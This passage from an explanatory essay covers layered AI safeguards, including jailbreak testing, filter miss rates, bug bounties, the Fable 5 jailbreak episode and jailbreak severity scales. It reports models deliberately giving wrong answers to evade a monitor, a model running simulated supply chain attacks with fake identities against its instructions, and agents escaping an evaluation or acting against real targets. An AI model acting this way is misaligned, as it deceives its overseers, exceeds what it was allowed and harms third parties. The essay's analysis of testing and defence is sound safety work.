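| System's success rate if the failures are unrelated | 1% | 1% |
| System's success rate if the same prompts defeat both layers | 5% | 1% |

If the model and filter in each system fail independently, both systems stop 99% of attacks. Without the filters, 20% of attacks would succeed on the strict model and all of them would succeed on the compliant one. A 99% blocking rate is consistent with any model on which between 1% and 100% of attacks would succeed without a filter.

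The last row of the table is calculated without assuming that the model's failures and the filter's are unrelated. Out of 1,000 attacks, the strict model complies with 200 and its filter misses 50. If the failures are unrelated, about ten of the 50 missed attacks will be among the 200. If the same prompts defeat both layers, all 50 will be, and the attack success rate rises from 1% to 5%. The compliant model's rate stays the same because it complies with everything the filter misses.

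Partial overlap also matters. If m is the share of attacks that the model gives in to, f the share of all attacks that the filter misses, and r the correlation between the two failures, then

system's success rate = mf + r × √(m(1 − m) × f(1 − f))

For the strict model, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the success rate from 1% to about 1.9%.

A filter and the model it protects are likely to fail on some of the same prompts. Anthropic, for instance, built its classifiers from its own Claude models, so the classifiers and the model they protect may have trouble with the same languages or codes. Attackers also keep the prompts that get past every layer and discard the rest. But the failures can be negatively related, because rewording a request to get past a filter may make it less effective on the model, as it probably did in the test by Chang and colleagues.

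Researchers have also defeated layered safeguards by attacking the layers one at a time.

Weaknesses that look harmless separately can be serious in combination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws, but at first thought the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. This attack, which could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent was using, succeeded about half the time. These were mostly conventional software flaws, not failures of a content filter, but testers who assessed each one separately would have missed the danger in the same way.

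A filter's miss rate can also depend on the model behind it. OpenAI instructed two models to answer questions about dangerous subjects wrongly on purpose and to avoid detection. The same monitor, which read only the models' written reasoning, caught nearly all of the deliberate mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% of those by GPT-6 Astra, which had more control over what it wrote. In a different test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack that Astra carried out on a forbidden target. These monitors look for misbehaviour by the model instead of harmful requests from users, but a developer who moves any filter to a new model should still measure its miss rate again.

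To separate the layers, a tester can run the same attacks on the model alone and on the full system. In Anthropic's automated test, the success rates were 86% and 4.4%, so the filters missed about 5% of the attacks that worked on the model:

4.4 / 86 ≈ 0.05

This calculation counts the filters' misses only among attacks that succeed against the model, so it does not assume that the filters and the model fail independently. A third run, with the filters in front of a model that has no refusal training, would show how the filters perform on their own.

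### Tests with the filters off

OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on Astra without its production safeguards, and cautions that they measure only one layer of protection. In one test, the attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it withholds harmful help in all of them. Astra did better than earlier models, which is evidence about the model rather than its filters.

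A test with the filters off can measure what a model does without being asked, rather than how well it resists jailbreaks. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on one such test of GPT-6 Astra. It placed the model in very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would attack outside targets to complete the exercise. In particular, it looked for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. Other language models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so no real system was at risk.

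According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the institute had switched off the classifiers OpenAI designed to block such activity. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply chain attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

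OpenAI gives different figures in its account of the institute's work. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in two of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The two accounts probably cover different sets of runs or use different definitions of an attack. Either way, the rate depended heavily on the wording of the task.

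Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, which may have changed its behavior. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act in real situations. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

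Nobody in this test tried to persuade Astra to do something forbidden. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious users and a model that takes unauthorised actions, and says its safeguards must cover both. A model could refuse every harmful request and still exceed its instructions on a legitimate task. The institute's percentages therefore do not measure how often a jailbreak would work on Astra, so we cannot use them as m in the calculation above. They also do not show how often the public version would complete such an attack with its classifiers on.

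Other tests measure what models can do with the filters off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute instructed models to take over part of a simulated company network. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had no security staff to respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result gives an idea of what the filters have to prevent, but it doesn't measure how hard they are to get past.

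### Where the filters may be absent

When a model's weights can be downloaded, users can run it on their own computers without any filter the developer provides, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. The UK AI Security Institute tested this on open-weight protein models and found it effective, but warned that users may undo the protection by training the models further.

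Developers of hosted models also give some people access with fewer restrictions. Security professionals have good reasons to want help that a public filter would block, and OpenAI has a programme for them called Trusted Access for Cyber. Official testers may receive a model with no classifiers. A blocking rate for the public product does not apply to these versions, and an attacker who took over an approved account could avoid some or all of the public filters.

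Testing can cause harm when filters are off. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers because it wanted to measure what the models could do in the hands of a capable attacker.

Developers also use models internally before the public can. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so no test of a public chat service would have covered them. OpenAI has since introduced separate safeguards for internal work with Astra. It monitors all use of the model with tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a task. The company also encrypts copies of the model and restricts access to them. A thief who obtained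 the weights would have the model without its hosted filters.

### The case for judging the whole system

Developers of hosted services have a strong reply to these concerns, since their users never reach the model without its filters. Someone who types a harmful request into ChatGPT or Claude has to get past both. Testing the model alone is like crash-testing a car without seat belts or airbags, from which a buyer would learn little about the risk of driving it. The UK AI Security Institute notes that the conditions of its July test do not reflect how the public accesses such models. OpenAI says its classifiers make harmful help much harder to obtain than its tests of the model alone would suggest.

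Judging a service only by its model can also lead a buyer to the wrong choice. If the same prompts defeat both layers, attacks succeed 5% of the time against the strict model's system and 1% of the time against the compliant model's system, yet a buyer who compared only the models would choose the strict one.

An imperfect filter can also help by making an attack take more work. Between two systems that the institute tested, the time an expert needed for a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours. With an increase like that, many less skilled or less patient people will give up, and those who continue will leave failed attempts that the operator can investigate.

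Blocking attacks can help defenders even if it only delays attackers. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a hosted system keeps a new ability from most attackers until they can get a similar one from an open-weight model without filters, defenders have several months to find and fix weaknesses.

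For a hosted service, the right measure of the risk from its users is how often attacks succeed against the whole system, filters included, provided the attacks and the judge were good enough. A company that ran this test can report that its service stopped 99% of a stated set of attacks, but to claim that its model resists 99% of attacks, it needs to test the model with the filters off.

The argument is weaker when the danger comes from the model's own actions. OpenAI considers alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) the main protection against this danger in large public releases. It treats monitoring as an additional layer and says nothing can substitute for alignment.

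## Finding and repairing flaws after release

Developers can change a hosted filter at any time, so they can still fix a flaw that their testers missed before release, but they first have to learn that it exists.

### What a filter's records reveal

Suppose the bookshop records the score of every message, including those the filter allows. One evening a customer sends four messages about the same novel, and they score 0.97, 0.71, 0.52 and 0.38. The filter's threshold is 0.40, so it blocks the first three and allows the fourth. The fourth message is a near miss because it scored just below the threshold. It also followed three blocked attempts, so the staff have good reason to check whether the assistant revealed the ending.

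Records can also reveal patterns across accounts. If 30 new accounts send almost the same paragraph on one day, somebody has probably shared a jailbreak, even if each message seems harmless by itself. Anthropic includes this kind of retrospective analysis in Claude Fable 5's defences.

The records are much less useful for finding attacks that the filter scores as harmless. The table gives invented figures for one day at the bookshop.

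| Score | Filter's decision | Messages | Attempts to get an ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | block | 100 | 20 |
| 0.20 to 0.39 | allow | 200 | 6 |
| Below 0.20 | allow | 9,700 | 4 |

If the staff read all 200 near misses, they will find six attempts, whereas reading 200 random messages from the bottom row gives them only an 8% chance of finding any. Yet the four attempts in that row may be the most important, because they could all use one technique that works every time. A developer who reads only near misses will mostly learn about attacks that its filter almost recognises.

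A larger, slower model can check some of the allowed messages later, when nobody is waiting for an answer. It may catch attacks that the filter missed, but if the developer trained both models on similar examples, both may miss the same attacks.

### Reports from outside

Someone who finds a jailbreak knows that it works, whatever score the filter gave it, so developers can learn about attacks missing from their own records by inviting outsiders to report them. Some do this through bug bounties, which pay for useful reports. According to 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, the company's bug bounty for AI systems receives hundreds of reports each month.

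The number of reports is a poor measure of how often a filter fails, since it also depends on the reward and on how many people take part. But a single report can correct a reassuring test result. FAR.AI's search with known techniques found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that by early August 2026, a universal jailbreak had obtained help with cyberattacks from the same model. Gleave runs FAR.AI.

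Researchers found that, among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria the company keeps private. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how many flaws these programmes uncover or how quickly the companies fix them.

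Other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines, and relies on the feedback buttons in its products for reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

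A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has an arrangement for sharing such findings, and its *Progress Update* says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer, with a limited period of secrecy while the developers work on repairs. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988.

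### From a report to a new filter

Suppose a customer tells the bookshop that the school-play request reveals endings. The developer first has to reproduce the result, because a customer's screenshot may have been edited or may show a different assistant. The developer tries the request on several novels, checks which version of the assistant answered, and finds out whether the input filter, the model and the output filter all failed.

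The quickest repair is to lower the threshold. If the request scores 0.38, lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35 will stop it, along with any harmless messages that score between those values. If the request scores 0.05, a threshold low enough to stop it would also block much of the shop's ordinary traffic, so the developer has to retrain the filter.

Retraining requires more than the one reported message. As Anthropic did for its classifiers, the developer adds many variations of that message and harmless messages that look similar, such as a teacher's question about which detective stories have been popular on stage.

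Retraining a filter changes the scores it gives to the same messages, so the developer has to choose a new threshold. The developer then tests the filter on the reported jailbreak, on older jailbreaks that the previous version caught, and on ordinary messages. If the filter passes, the developer releases it and waits for the next report.

In 2024, researchers proposed a version of this cycle called rapid response. A developer watches for new jailbreaks instead of trying to anticipate every one, uses a language model to generate many variations of the few examples observed, and trains a filter on those variations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's view that repairs must take a long time, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after only a few examples.

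Rapid response still depends on somebody noticing the attack, and by then the first successful attackers may already have what they wanted. A narrow repair can also have side effects. When He and colleagues trained a model to resist a few kinds of prompt injection, it became more vulnerable to an unfamiliar kind. This result is about a model rather than a filter that detects attacks, but a developer should check for the same problem after retraining a filter.

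### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners for defensive work. It added much stronger safeguards to Fable 5 for public use, and in the month before release it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, people inside and outside the company also attacked the system before launch. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Anthropic said that none of the testers had found a universal jailbreak.

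Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the next day, the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand a conversation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The same question soon got a normal answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

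Soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and published screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from the model, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. In its view, the hacker had persuaded the model to continue after it had refused, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the greatest dangers.

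The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If Anthropic is right, the screenshots are evidence of a weakness in the model's refusal training, but not of a failure of the whole system on requests its classifiers should block. However, Anthropic was judging its own product, and SecurityWeek does not report an independent check of the answers.

Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. How reassuring this is depends on how the review was done. A search limited to attacks that the classifiers had flagged would have missed any they scored as harmless, while a separate review of the model's answers might have found some of them.

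Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found another way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to press reports collected by Financial Express, Amazon raised the matter with senior US officials on Thursday, 11 June. One source said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model, though it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative.

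On Friday, 12 June, the government imposed export controls on both models. The controls barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Officials said they had spent almost a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but a source familiar with the company's position said it had suddenly been given 90 minutes.

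The government reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method Amazon found. The report did not explain what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed the suggestion and said the White House had never raised it in their conversations.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives then asked the government to lift the controls. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, they argued that other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could also find software flaws, and that the controls took good tools away from defenders. Their letter came before Anthropic publicly described Amazon's findings, so it is better evidence about the models' general abilities than about this jailbreak.

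On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier.

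### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. Its main evidence is that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. All eight models it lists, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code to exploit the one vulnerability. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

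The comparison is good evidence that these particular answers gave attackers little new information, provided that the weaker models had no extra help. A vulnerability is easier to find if someone has already pointed to the faulty part of the program, and Anthropic's announcement does not specify how much information the weaker models were given.

It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done on other tasks. A technique that gives access to work weaker models can also do might still give access to work they cannot. To find out, a tester would have to use Amazon's technique on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it has not described such a test in its announcement.

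According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which imposed the controls. Its reported opinion supports Anthropic's view that the original safeguards were not generally weak, but Anthropic gives no blocking rates, attack budgets or other results from CAISI's tests.

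### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic judges that this is too little to help an attacker.

The percentage comes from a test of a known flaw, so it shows that the repair works on that flaw, not what share of all jailbreaks Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the number of attempts nor how much they differed. If they were near copies of Amazon's prompts, even thousands of them would reveal little about how well the classifier blocks a reworded version. The announcement also omits the old classifier's blocking rate on the same attempts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

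Blocked requests can also still be answered, because Fable 5 passes them to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. It has safeguards too, but some attackers whose requests count as blocked may still get the help they wanted. To measure how often this happens, testers would have to judge the final answer, whichever model wrote it.

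The bookshop's developer could block 99% of school-play requests by training the filter to react to the words "school play", but a customer who asked for a puppet show would still get the ending. To check for this, the developer can sort variations of the jailbreak into families, such as stage plays, radio scripts and puppet shows. The developer then trains the filter on all but one family and tests it on the one left out, repeating this for each family. If the filter blocks 99% of variations from the families it was trained on but only 40% from those left out, it has mostly learned to recognize its training examples.

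This test includes only variations that the developer has thought of. In a more demanding test, skilled attackers receive details of the repair and many attempts to obtain the same kind of help by any method. For Fable 5, the result would be most informative if Anthropic published the attackers' budget, the success rates before and after the repair, and the share of harmless coding requests that each version blocked.

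Other evidence about Fable 5 is relevant but does not replace such a test. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, but the attacks combined known techniques and were not designed around the repair. Anthropic has also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where anyone can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Participants don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and can publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The programme offers no payment, which may discourage some of the people most likely to find a serious flaw.

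Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say by how much. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

### Severity and frequency

If 1% of attacks on the bookshop's assistant succeed, the blocking rate is 99%, regardless of how much harm those attacks do. Revealing endings that anyone can look up in an online encyclopedia does little harm, but a single attack that reveals the ending of a novel due out next month could spoil it for thousands of readers.

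The same contrast exists within Fable 5. In Anthropic's comparison, much weaker models could provide the same cybersecurity help that Amazon obtained with its jailbreak. But Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. A rare jailbreak that gave access to those biological capabilities would matter more than a common one that gave the cybersecurity help Amazon reported.

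The dispute between Anthropic and the government was largely about severity. Both knew a technique had got past the filter, but they had no agreed way to decide how serious that was. In July 2026, Anthropic therefore proposed a severity scale that it had drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

### Anthropic's draft scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

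- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that produces many false leads gets a lower score for capability gain, because the attacker still needs an expert to identify the useful leads. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. A technique scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work to find and a trusted researcher has kept it confidential.

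The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Staff cannot lower this level, but they can raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or will take a long time to repair. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could do so would have had a high capability gain. Today, a jailbreak that produced the same answer would have zero gain, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

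If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right and also holds for other targets, Amazon's jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, even if it had worked every time. The rating would be higher, at the same blocking rate, if the technique could also have found vulnerabilities that other models could not find.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

Later in 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which also covers cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the two documents strikingly similar. Anthropic is a member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that the company helped write the Forum's framework.

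| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily an attacker can use it | Ease of weaponisation, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Scores | Added together; capability gain goes up to 4 | 0 to 3 on each axis, added together |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
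| Limits on the rating | Staff can raise it but not lower it | Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling |
| No gain over existing tools | CJS-0 | Left to ordinary policies and security ratings |

The Forum groups the two axes about what an attacker gains under "severity" and the other two under "likelihood". Likelihood here refers to how easily people can find and use a technique, so it is not an attack success rate either.

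On the Forum's scale, a three for capability gain means the jailbroken model is about as capable in cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. A three for scope means the technique works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without being redesigned. A three for deployment means a novice could use the technique with little effort to carry out an automated attack.

Adding the scores can rank a jailbreak with a low capability gain above a far more powerful one unless capability gain gets special treatment. Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other axes, for a total of 10. Another releases the model's full abilities but is harder to find and use, so it scores 3, 3, 1 and 1, for a total of 8. The Forum's ceiling can prevent this ranking by limiting the rating of jailbreaks with a low capability gain. Anthropic's draft has a special rule for a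 gain of zero but not for a gain of one, and its staff cannot lower a rating that is too high.

Both frameworks compare a jailbreak with tools that attackers already have. In an example from Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would add nothing if criminals could already buy an equally good service. The Forum stresses that a score of zero does not make a jailbreak harmless. It also expects the comparison to change as models improve, so the same technique could get a lower score in 2028 than in 2026 even if nobody has fixed the flaw.

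This makes sense for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it gives a jailbreak a lower rating if another company's model offers the same help with weaker safeguards. Each developer could then treat its own flaws as minor because attackers can go elsewhere, and the help would remain available from all of them.

The rating also depends on the setting. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, Microsoft recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. The same jailbreak can be harmless in a chatbot that only writes text and serious in an agent that can open a company's files.

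Version 1.0 is the latest known version of the Forum's framework. Its scoring may change, because the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on this version in the meantime. Both scales leave open who should do the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's draft, but warned that developers who grade reports about their own models have a reason to score those reports too low. They recommend that developers publish their criteria, let researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publish statistics on how often they overrule the expert.
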